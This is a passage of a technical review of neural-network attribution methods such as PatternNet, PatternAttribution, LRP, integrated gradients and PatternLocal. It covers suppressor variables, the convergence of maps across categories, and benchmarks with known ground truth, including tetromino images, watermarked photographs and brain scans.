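Kindermans and colleagues derived the linear and two-part estimators from the condition that makes $\rho$ perfect, so their high scores are unsurprising. Testing on separate images rules out that the patterns only fit coincidences in the training data, but it does not show that $\rho$ measures the right thing.

Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, found a bad estimator that gets a perfect score. It returns the true signal plus the distractor multiplied by some number $m$. For $m = 2$ and the input $(4, 3)$, the estimate is

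$$(1, 0) + 2 \times (3, 3) = (7, 6).$$

The filter still extracts the right output from it, because $7 - 6 = 1$. The remainder is $(-3, -3)$, which contains only the disturbance, so $\rho$ is 1. For $m = 1$ the estimate is the entire input, as with the identity estimator. The score therefore penalises signal left in the estimated distractor but not distractor left in the estimated signal.

Harbecke and colleagues proposed replacing the 1 in the formula with the best correlation between the output and a weighted sum of the estimated signal:

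$$\rho'(S) = \max_{v_1} \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\, v_1^\top S(x)\big) - \max_{v_2} \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\, v_2^\top (x - S(x))\big).$$

This does not solve the problem. Choosing $v_1 = w$ extracts the output exactly from any estimate that satisfies $w^\top S(x) = y$, so the first term is still 1. The estimate $(7, 6)$ gets a perfect score under the new formula too.

The gap matters less for the estimators that PatternNet uses. The linear estimator multiplies one fixed direction by $y$, so it cannot copy the distractor into its estimate. Among estimators of this form, only the direction given by the covariance formula achieves a perfect $\rho$. The two-part estimator is less constrained, because many pairs of directions can have the same total covariance.

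The most secure result from the $\rho$ experiment is that, in VGG-16, whatever varies with a neuron's output seldom lies in the direction of that neuron's weights. Neither the filters nor the random directions had been chosen to score well on $\rho$, and in the higher layers the filters scored hardly better than the random directions.

Harbecke and colleagues also tried PatternAttribution on text, using a network that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The maps highlighted word pairs with a clear sentiment and gave little weight to uninformative ones. The researchers judged this by reading examples, so their results show that the maps are plausible but not that they describe the network's decision.

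### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

The last layers of a network distinguish between categories, so a map explaining why VGG-16 classifies an image as a cat should differ from one explaining why it does not classify the image as a dog. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the two maps are almost identical for many methods that modify the backward pass, a group in which they include PatternAttribution.

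Several tests used 200 ImageNet images. One replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. In one PatternAttribution example, randomising the last layer changed only the sign of the map. Another test left the network intact and asked for an explanation of a randomly chosen category. The maps of the affected methods again hardly changed.

Their explanation comes from multiplying matrices. PatternAttribution's backward pass starts with a list of numbers that says which output to explain. Each layer multiplies this list by a matrix made from the entries of $w \odot a_+$, so the final map is the result of many multiplications. Suppose that four layers in a row all have the matrix

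$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$ for "cat", the four multiplications give $(41, -40)$. Starting from $(0, 1)$ for "dog", they give $(-40, 41)$. The starting points were perpendicular, but the results point in almost opposite directions. Each multiplication triples the component along $(1, -1)$ and leaves the component along $(1, 1)$ unchanged, so after four layers the first has grown by a factor of 81 relative to the second. Scaling the map for display removes its overall size, which leaves little except the sign to distinguish "cat" from "dog".

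A matrix has *rank 1* if its outputs all lie on one line. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches rank 1 under mild conditions. The proof covers a common form of LRP, but not PatternAttribution, whose matrices can have negative entries. A product of such matrices approaches rank 1 only if each layer stretches some directions much more than others. The direction one layer stretches most must also feed into the direction the next layer stretches most, or the layers could undo each other's effect.

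Sixt and colleagues therefore measured these properties in VGG-16. The gap between the largest and second-largest stretching factors was much wider for PatternAttribution's matrices than for the plain weights, and the directions were also better aligned between some layers. They also inserted random numbers at a late layer and followed them backwards. The results from two random starting points usually pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.99. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but still exponentially. They acknowledge that the evidence for PatternAttribution comes from a single set of patterns.

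For PatternNet, the convergence follows fairly directly from the correction. Turning a filter into a pattern means multiplying it by a covariance matrix, which pulls it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Repeating this multiplication is a standard way to find that direction, called *power iteration*. In the two-step network above, the hidden neurons have the filters $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, which are 45 degrees apart, but their patterns are $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. PatternNet would therefore draw nearly the same map for almost any output neuron connected to them. The same loss of differences between filters made brain maps more repeatable, but in a deep network some of those differences separate one category from another.

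Sixt and colleagues derive this link from a slightly different formula for $a_+$. They subtract the average of $y$ over activating inputs, whereas the original formula subtracts its average over all inputs. The original numerator therefore has an extra term, a multiple of the average activating input $E_+[x]$. Inputs to the inner layers of VGG-16 are never negative, and neurons in the same layer probably have similar average activating inputs. The extra term would then make their patterns more alike, so the original formula is unlikely to avoid the problem.

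Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be desirable for PatternNet if the common direction is the signal's. Convergence is harder to defend for PatternAttribution, which is meant to show what contributed to a particular output. It could also help explain why PatternAttribution did so well when patches were removed. ImageNet photographs usually show a single object, so a map that highlights this object regardless of the category being explained would still mark the patches that matter.

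### Replies to the criticism

Arras and colleagues suggested that the effect matters only in extremely deep networks, after LRP had correctly located objects in a question-answering task with computer-generated images. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the setup with LRP, though not with PatternAttribution, and compared 1,000 maps. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left the map visually unchanged. Changing the question did change the map, because this network combines the question with the image features before its final layers. LRP could therefore locate the right object even though its map did not visibly depend on which answer was being explained.

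Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) came closest to a defence in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One co-author, Klaus-Robert Müller, also worked on PatternNet, but the team did not test the pattern methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP do worse than gradients in tests that randomise weights, but better in tests that hide parts of the image. They give two reasons not to rank methods by randomisation tests.

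First, noise improves the score. Two maps of pure noise look different, so a method that adds noise appears very sensitive to the network's weights. Second, randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever the later weights are. Regions with large activations will also probably keep a large influence after this randomisation. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure.

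Both points are good reasons not to treat the largest change as the best result, but they do less to answer the specific complaint about PatternAttribution. Neither asking about another category nor passing random numbers backwards through the trained network randomises any weights. Shared early layers can explain why maps for two categories resemble each other, but not why they are almost identical. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that changing a model's parameters and predictions should change its explanation.

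Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer another explanation for maps that ignore the later layers in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They studied guided backpropagation, LRP and similar methods, all of which discard some negative terms during the backward pass. They proved that, for a random network with one very wide hidden layer, such a map approximates the input image. A map can therefore have clear outlines even if the network has learned nothing. PatternNet and PatternAttribution do not discard these negative terms, so the proof does not cover them. It is still a reason for caution about another of Kindermans and colleagues' arguments, that their maps look sharper than those of older methods and that PatternNet recovers something close to the original image.

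### The link to Taylor decomposition

PatternAttribution had a second theoretical justification besides the linear model. Kindermans and colleagues presented it as a version of *deep Taylor decomposition*, which explains a neuron by comparing its input with a *root point*, an input for which the weighted sum is zero. Moving from the input to the root point along a direction $v$ gives the attribution

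$$\frac{w \odot v}{w^\top v}\,y.$$

Choosing $v = x$ gives basic LRP, $v = w$ gives the filter-based estimator, and $v = a_+$ gives PatternAttribution, where the root point is the estimated distractor. The choice $v = (0, 1)$ is also allowed, but in the two-channel example it assigns all the credit to the channel without signal.

Sixt and Landgraf showed that the theory is just as permissive for deep networks. If the root points stay the same when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point. If the root points move with the input, they can be chosen to justify any map. PatternAttribution's root point, $x - a_+\,w^\top x$, generally moves with the input. The method therefore has to be justified by the argument about signal and distractor, because the Taylor decomposition would support a wrong map equally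 well.

### Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

PatternAttribution also shares a weakness with ordinary gradients. If the output has stopped rising because a neuron has reached its limit, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, even for the feature that raised the output. *Integrated gradients*, another common method, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. However, it assigns attribution to suppressors.

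Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, combined PatternAttribution with integrated gradients by averaging PatternAttribution's modified gradient along the path that integrated gradients uses. They tested it on a two-channel model whose output rises with the signal and then stays flat. PatternAttribution gave zero on the flat part, and integrated gradients assigned credit to the noise channel. The combined method assigned credit to the signal channel throughout and almost none to the noise channel.

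However, PatternAttribution does not remove the disturbance from the signal channel. For a linear model, it multiplies each integrated-gradients score by the corresponding pattern entry. With the input $(4, 3)$ and a reference of zero, the scores change from $(4, -3)$ to $(4, 0)$, although the signal contributes only 1 to the output. If the disturbance is −3 instead of 3, the result is $(-2, 0)$, so the signal channel gets a negative score even though the signal's contribution is still positive.

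Schwarzenberg and Castle also repeated the patch-removal experiment on VGG-16 with 50,000 images. Their method did better than the nine alternatives they tested, though they caution that the comparison is definitive only for methods without adjustable settings. PatternAttribution did about as well as guided backpropagation, which Kindermans and colleagues had rejected because it failed on a linear model and had left out of their own patch-removal comparison. Tests with known suppressors are more direct. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on such a benchmark for nonlinear problems.

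## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody can list which pixels in an ordinary photograph carry information about its class, so a map of a real image can't be checked directly. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, cite a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods relied on anecdotal evidence alone and one in five on user studies. Other papers use removal tests like the one described earlier, which can give a map a higher score for highlighting suppressors.

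Synthetic data avoid the problem because their creator decides which features depend on the target. Most of the tests below use the *statistical association property* as their scoring rule, which requires every feature marked as important to be statistically dependent on the target. Not everyone accepts this rule, but it is precise enough to test.

### Exact scores for two features

Wilming and colleagues, in their theoretical paper, derive the scores that common methods give on the two-feature problem behind the formula for the best weights quoted earlier. The target, +1 or −1, is only in feature 1, and both features have Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Scaled to length 1, the weights are

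$$w = \alpha\left(1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

For $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio $c\,s_1/s_2$ is 1.01 and the gradient is $(0.70, -0.71)$. A gradient map would show the suppressor very slightly brighter than the only informative feature. Putting the same values into the formulas for three other methods gives:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (suppressor) |
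|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the output (linear pattern, unscaled) | 0.91 | 0 |

The second row is a simple version of the removal test. A map that correctly left out feature 2 would score lower on this test, because removing feature 2 makes the predictions worse.

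Several other popular methods also mark the suppressor. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs around one input, so if the original model is linear, LIME returns roughly its weights. Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP, a method based on game theory, multiply each weight by how far the feature is from a reference value. Counterfactual explanations find the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. That change is along the weight vector, so here it alters feature 2 about as much as feature 1, although changing feature 2 in the real world would not affect the target.

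The linear pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, because its covariance with the output is the sum of two terms that cancel:

$$\alpha\,c\,s_1 s_2 - \alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0.$$

Two less common methods also give zero. One plots the model's average output for each value of a feature, and the other measures how much that average varies. Wilming and colleagues attribute these successes to the use of statistics from the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between the features still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, which even depends on the value of feature 1. The successful methods also consider each feature alone, whereas SHAP is designed to consider features in combination. Feature 2 provides information about the output only when feature 1 is known.

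The right answer is less clear if the suppressor contains a trace of the signal. The suppressor's score should then be nonzero, but Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rule for what it should be.

### Linear images

Wilming and colleagues moved up to images of 8 × 8 pixels in their paper on linear ground-truth data. They used the same layout as the 64-channel simulation by Haufe and colleagues, with signal in the two left corners, a distractor in the two upper corners and correlated noise everywhere. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regression on them. Every map scored at chance level when there was no signal. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, and the maps differed greatly.

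They used two scores. The first is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the second, they set a threshold that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below and calculated what share of the pixels above it were informative. The second score penalizes missed pixels less, which is reasonable because a model doesn't have to use every informative pixel.

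The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were nearly perfect on both scores. LIME and two methods based on shuffling reached about 0.6 on the first, and SHAP and LRP were in between. LRP and the shuffling methods gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor.

Plain gradients also marked the upper right corner. But when Wilming and colleagues scored the maps that the neural-network methods produced for single images, gradients came third, behind the two pattern methods and ahead of LRP. In a harder version, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, entirely underneath the distractor. The second score then dropped substantially for the methods that mark suppressors, because the classifier had to rely more on the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance.

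PatternNet succeeded even though its maps for single images looked like its average map for the whole dataset and hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain. This didn't hurt its results here because the signal was always in the same place.

### Tetrominoes on noise

The XAI-TRIS benchmark moves the signal around and makes the problem nonlinear. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In each of its four tasks, a classifier has to tell two classes apart.

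| Task | How the classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the upper left or an L at the lower right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but the shape rescales the background |
| Moving | A T or an L in any position and any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other |

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a grey photograph. In white noise, each pixel is independent of its neighbours. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, so a classifier can use a pixel just outside the tetromino as a suppressor, because its value helps estimate the noise on a pixel inside.

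The classifiers seem to have benefited from this. In the linear task, logistic regression was right 90% of the time on white noise when the shape made up 3% of the mixture. On smoothed noise, it was right 100% of the time even though the shape made up only 2%. Noise cancellation is probably the reason, because the total noise was normalised in the same way for both backgrounds.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen methods on three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They used three scores:

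- *Precision* takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as there are informative ones and calculates what share of them are informative.
- *Earth mover's distance* treats the map as a pile of earth and measures how far one would have to move it to cover the tetromino evenly. They rescale it so that 1 is perfect.
- *Importance mass accuracy* is the share of the map's total importance that lies on informative pixels.

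In the two-channel example, the gradient map $(1, -1)$ would have an importance mass accuracy of 0.5 and the pattern $(1, 0)$ would have 1.

In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The clearest drop was in the moving task, where a smaller share of the importance fell on the shape. Clark and colleagues attribute the worse maps to suppressors. This is plausible, but in every task except XOR they had also made the shapes fainter on smoothed noise, so that the problem wouldn't be too easy for the classifiers. In the multiplicative task, they lowered the setting for the shape's strength from 0.64 to 0.04. The fainter shapes may account for some of the drop in those three tasks.

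No method was always best, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. Clark and colleagues plot the scores for plain gradients, one of the sixteen methods, but draw no separate conclusion about them.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, where PatternAttribution had the highest importance mass accuracy on white noise for two of the three classifiers. They also did well on XOR, but poorly on most other nonlinear problems, especially the moving task. Their patterns are averages over the training images, which work when the shapes stay in place, but in the moving task the average contains shapes in every position. The convolutional networks needed for the pattern methods did not train reliably on XOR, so the XOR results for these methods come only from the fully connected network.

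XOR is also a problem for the scoring rule. In both classes, each shape is bright half of the time and dark the other half, so a single tetromino pixel is statistically independent of the class. Only the combination of the two shapes is informative. If the statistical association property is taken literally, no pixel should be marked. Clark and colleagues still count the tetromino pixels as important, because those pixels determine the class by construction.

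### Why an edge detector can win

Clark and colleagues also scored maps that ignore the classifier. One came from the *Laplace filter*, a standard edge detector that adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. The filter beat nearly all the explanation methods in the moving and XOR tasks with smoothed noise.

This is probably because smoothed noise changes slowly from pixel to pixel, so a background pixel is close to the average of its neighbours and the filter returns almost zero. The tetromino has much sharper edges, so the filter detects it without using any information about the task. In the moving task, the blocks were only four pixels wide, so an edge detector had little interior to miss. Clark and colleagues advise caution about that task because its shapes stood out so much.

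The filter's success reflects poorly on the explanation methods, but it also shows a weakness in the benchmark. If the informative object is the most conspicuous thing in the image, a method that just responds to edges will score well.

More realistic benchmarks can have the same weakness. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The classifier has to label the lesions as regular or irregular in shape. The surrounding tissue can act as a suppressor, since it helps the classifier estimate how the brain would look under the lesion. But the lesions are light spots on darker tissue, so a method could find them by brightness alone.

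### Images with an empty block

A gradient map can also highlight an uninformative region for a reason unrelated to noise cancellation. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same square pattern of lines in every image.

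Networks trained in the standard way classified 99.99% of new images correctly, yet their gradients highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit. Replacing all of the uninformative block's pixels with zeros left almost every prediction unchanged, so the block was not a suppressor. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They call the effect *feature leakage*. The map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. A simplified version of their data makes this easy to follow. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the target $y$, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five numbers always gives $y$, so the gradient is

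$$(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

for every input. It marks the one number that contains the signal and four that are empty, because $y$ could have appeared in any of them.

There is no noise to cancel in this example. The five numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the filter is proportional to the pattern, and converting one into the other would not help. All five satisfy the statistical association property, since each varies with $y$ over the whole dataset. They are empty only in particular inputs, and a property of the whole dataset doesn't determine what the map of a single input should show.

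A linear model has the same gradient for every input. The gradient of a network with rectifiers can vary with the input, but it need not be larger in the block that contains the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a classifier with the widest possible gap between the classes can have a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal can appear and zero in the blocks where it never does. A trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way.

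*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered slightly to provoke mistakes, largely removed the effect. Networks trained this way highlighted only the digit, and in the simplified data only the number containing the signal. Shah and colleagues leave open how this works. In a linear model, the most damaging change of length $\epsilon$ lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so adversarial training discourages long weight vectors, much as a ridge penalty does. It should also pull a filter towards its pattern, making the filter cancel somewhat less noise.

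Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero and trained a new network on the result. Then they did the same with the smallest gradients. For standard networks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better predictions whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave better predictions.

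Noise cancellation could produce this reversal. In Haufe and colleagues' Gaussian example, with class means of ±1.5 and weights of $(1, 2)$, channel 2 has the larger weight but is useless by itself, while channel 1 alone classifies about 93% of cases correctly. But the pixel experiment does not separate noise cancellation from feature leakage. The kept pixels also differ from image to image, so the outline they form may help the new network recognise the object.

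### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues (2026) studied what drives attribution maps in photographs. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs: one on images where a watermark was a confounder, one on images where the watermark was balanced across the two classes, and one on images without watermarks. For testing, they made two versions of each image that differed only in whether the watermark was present.

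Their measure is the average importance of a watermark pixel divided by that of a pixel in the whole image. A value of 2 means the watermark pixels received twice the average importance. They set out what several explanations would predict.

| If this drives the maps | The watermark's importance should be |
|---|---|
| Information about the class | Highest when it was a confounder in training |
| Suppression | Higher after balanced training than after training without watermarks |
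| Novelty | High only for networks that had never seen a watermark |
| Visual salience | High whenever the test image has a watermark, whatever the training |

Here are the averages for cat images with a watermark. LRP appears twice because two versions were tested. *Deconvolution* is the DeConvNet method mentioned earlier, and *gradient SHAP* approximates SHAP using gradients.

| Method | Confounder in training | Balanced in training | Never in training |
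|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same images scored between 0.99 and 1.24. The Laplace filter, which does not use the networks, scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in these scores each factor explained.

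| Method | Watermark present or absent in the test image | Confounder or balanced in training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The main result is in the first two columns of percentages. The maps were bright wherever there was a watermark, and they looked almost the same whether the network had been misled by the watermark or had learned that it was uninformative. The networks trained with the confounder performed worse on balanced images, which shows that they had learned to use it. This is a problem for anyone who uses such maps to find shortcuts. A watermark that moved from image to image gave similar results.

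Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience drives the maps more than information or suppression does. The last column qualifies this slightly, because what a network had seen in training also mattered, especially for deconvolution. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored highest, which fits novelty as a second influence. Clark and colleagues accept that neither novelty nor information can be dismissed completely.

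### Inverted colours and lightness

"Salience" could mean brightness or sharp edges, and a watermark has both. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the study with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 was brightest and 1 was darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them equally well, but the watermark now consisted of small numbers instead of large ones.

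The watermark now lowered the importance of the area under gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and also under integrated gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. It still raised the importance under deconvolution and LRP-αβ. The Laplace filter gives the same result on both scales once the sign is dropped, so edges alone can't explain the reversal.

Multiplication by the input is a simpler explanation for the reversal. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives a pixel with a large value a large score even if its gradient is the same as everywhere else. Gradient SHAP does much the same, as does LRP-ε in a linear model. Reversing the colour scale makes the large values small, so the scores of those pixels become small too.

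In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. For the confounded set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class. Networks trained on the confounded set scored 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on the balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness.

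Most maps again failed to show this. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whatever the training. Only deconvolution behaved as a method should if it reflects what the network learned. After confounded training, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened images than in normal ones, and after the other two kinds of training it showed no noticeable difference. Deconvolution probably did better here because it doesn't multiply by the input.

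### Salience and noise cancellation

The watermark study does not affect the results for linear models, which follow from algebra. But it makes noise cancellation less convincing as the default explanation for a bright region in a photograph's attribution map. If suppression had been the main cause, the watermark should have been brighter for networks trained on balanced watermarks than for networks that had never seen one, but it was dimmer with all five methods.

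This was a weak test of suppression, though, because the watermark lowered scores only slightly, so a network could gain little by suppressing it. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark. Balanced training raised the 0.87 only to 0.89. In the two-channel example, by contrast, cancelling the disturbance raises the share of variation explained from a tenth to all of it.

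The balanced networks may have relied less on the top of the image, where the watermark always appeared, and identified the animal from the rest. This would be simpler than subtracting the watermark, and the scores for clean images fit this explanation. With integrated gradients, the relative importance of that area in clean cat images was 1.03 for balanced networks and 1.17 for networks trained without watermarks.

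Salience may also explain some of the importance assigned to pixels outside the tetromino. Smoothed noise contains large bright and dark patches, and a method that multiplies by the input will tend to mark them whether or not the network uses them to cancel noise. The linear images are better evidence for suppression, because the weights were large in the distractor's corner.

The study did not include plain gradients among its five methods, which is its main gap for the question of gradient maps. Plain gradients aren't multiplied by the input, so a pixel's brightness doesn't directly scale its importance score. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so adding a watermark to a test image would not change it. In a deep network, a watermark can change the gradient by switching rectifiers on or off, but the results for the other methods don't show by how much. The study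 also used one type of convolutional network for each task and left the methods at their default settings.

Of the five methods, deconvolution is the closest to a plain gradient, since the two are identical in a linear model. It was the method least affected by the watermark's presence and most affected by training. Plain gradients might behave similarly, but deconvolution treats rectifiers differently, so plain gradients would need to be tested separately.

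## Newer corrections for nonlinear models

PatternNet and PatternAttribution correct every neuron in a network, using patterns averaged over the training images. These averages help little when the signal's position varies between images, and errors in one layer carry over to the next. Newer methods make the correction in only one place, either in the neighbourhood of one input, in the curves of an additive model, in the data before training, or in one hidden layer.

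### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, introduces PatternLocal, which explains one prediction at a time. It needs the model, the input and the training data, and it works in three steps.

1. Simplify the input, for example by grouping an image's pixels into small patches called superpixels.
2. Fit a linear stand-in that imitates the model near this input. LIME does this by replacing random sets of patches with a reference value and recording how the output changes. The stand-in's weights $w$ are a filter.
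3. Apply the stand-in to the training data, which gives each example an output $\tilde y = w^\top x$. Then regress each feature on $\tilde y$, giving more weight to examples that resemble the input.

The result is a local version of the formula that converts filters into patterns:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty. The regression uses the stand-in's output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task, not the model.

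Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features. Two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and each signal has variance 1. The features are

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. Feature 3 is a suppressor, because it contains only the disturbance. The best model uses it to clean the other two features and then multiplies the results:

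$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

Differentiating gives the gradient $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = -1$ and $d = 1$, the input is $(3, -2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor has the largest derivative. If the disturbance also has variance 1, multiplying this gradient by the data covariance gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

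The suppressor's entry becomes zero and the other two stay the same. This happens for every input, because the suppressor's entry is the variance of $d$ times $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is always zero for this model.

### How local PatternLocal can be

This calculation used the covariance of the whole dataset, whereas PatternLocal is supposed to use the data near the input. The paper states the result for any round neighbourhood, but the derivation in its supplement uses the full variances of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, which are correct only if every training example is weighted equally.

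For Gaussian data the local covariance can be worked out exactly. Suppose an example at distance $r$ from the input gets the weight $\exp(-r^2/2b^2)$, where $b$ is the width of the neighbourhood. Then

$$\Sigma_{\text{near}} = \left(\Sigma_x^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{b^2} I\right)^{-1}.$$

This is the ordinary data covariance when $b$ is very large, and almost $b^2 I$ when $b$ is very small. Multiplying the weights by $b^2 I$ leaves their direction unchanged, so a narrow neighbourhood returns the raw weights, including the suppressor's weight. The table shows the example above, rescaled so that feature 2 has a score of 1.

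| Width $b$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.49 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Raw gradient | −0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

Two randomly chosen examples are typically about 3 apart, so the neighbourhood at $b = 1$ is not especially small, yet the suppressor's score is already two thirds of feature 2's. In a simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues with 2,500 samples, the suppressor's average score was close to zero, so suitable settings exist, but for data like these they must make the covariance hardly local at all. The explanation can still differ between inputs because the weights differ.

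One possible fix is to stretch the neighbourhood in the same directions as the data. For Gaussian data, the local covariance is then a smaller copy of $\Sigma_x$, so the suppressor's score is zero at any width.

The formula also assumes that the features and $\tilde y$ average zero within the neighbourhood. If they don't, the formula gives a multiple of the input itself when the neighbourhood is very narrow, because the regression has no intercept. The resulting map would look like the input image.

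### PatternLocal on tetrominoes, brain scans and EEG

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the XAI-TRIS tetromino tasks, against LIME, five gradient-based methods and two edge filters. It was clearly the best method on XOR and on the moving task with white noise. On the moving task with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods by a wide margin, but the edge filters, which don't use the model, did as well or better.

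A variant of the XOR task gives more direct evidence about suppressors because it keeps the signal strength fixed while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. As the noise became more correlated, the maps of every other method got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about the same. The original benchmark gives less clear evidence because, in most of its tasks, the shapes were also fainter when the noise was smoothed.

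The comparison favours PatternLocal in one respect, because it had more settings to tune. The researchers tried up to 200 combinations of settings for each method on validation images and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known answer. PatternLocal had four settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, though one of them, the ridge penalty $\lambda$, only rescales the map. LIME had one setting and plain gradients had none. Someone explaining a real model has no known answer to tune against, and the width matters a great deal.

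The results were mixed for the brain scans with artificial lesions described earlier. The table gives the earth mover's distance between map and lesions, and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only the parts of each map with an importance above 0.9, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Outside lesions, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside lesions, above 0.9 |
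|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

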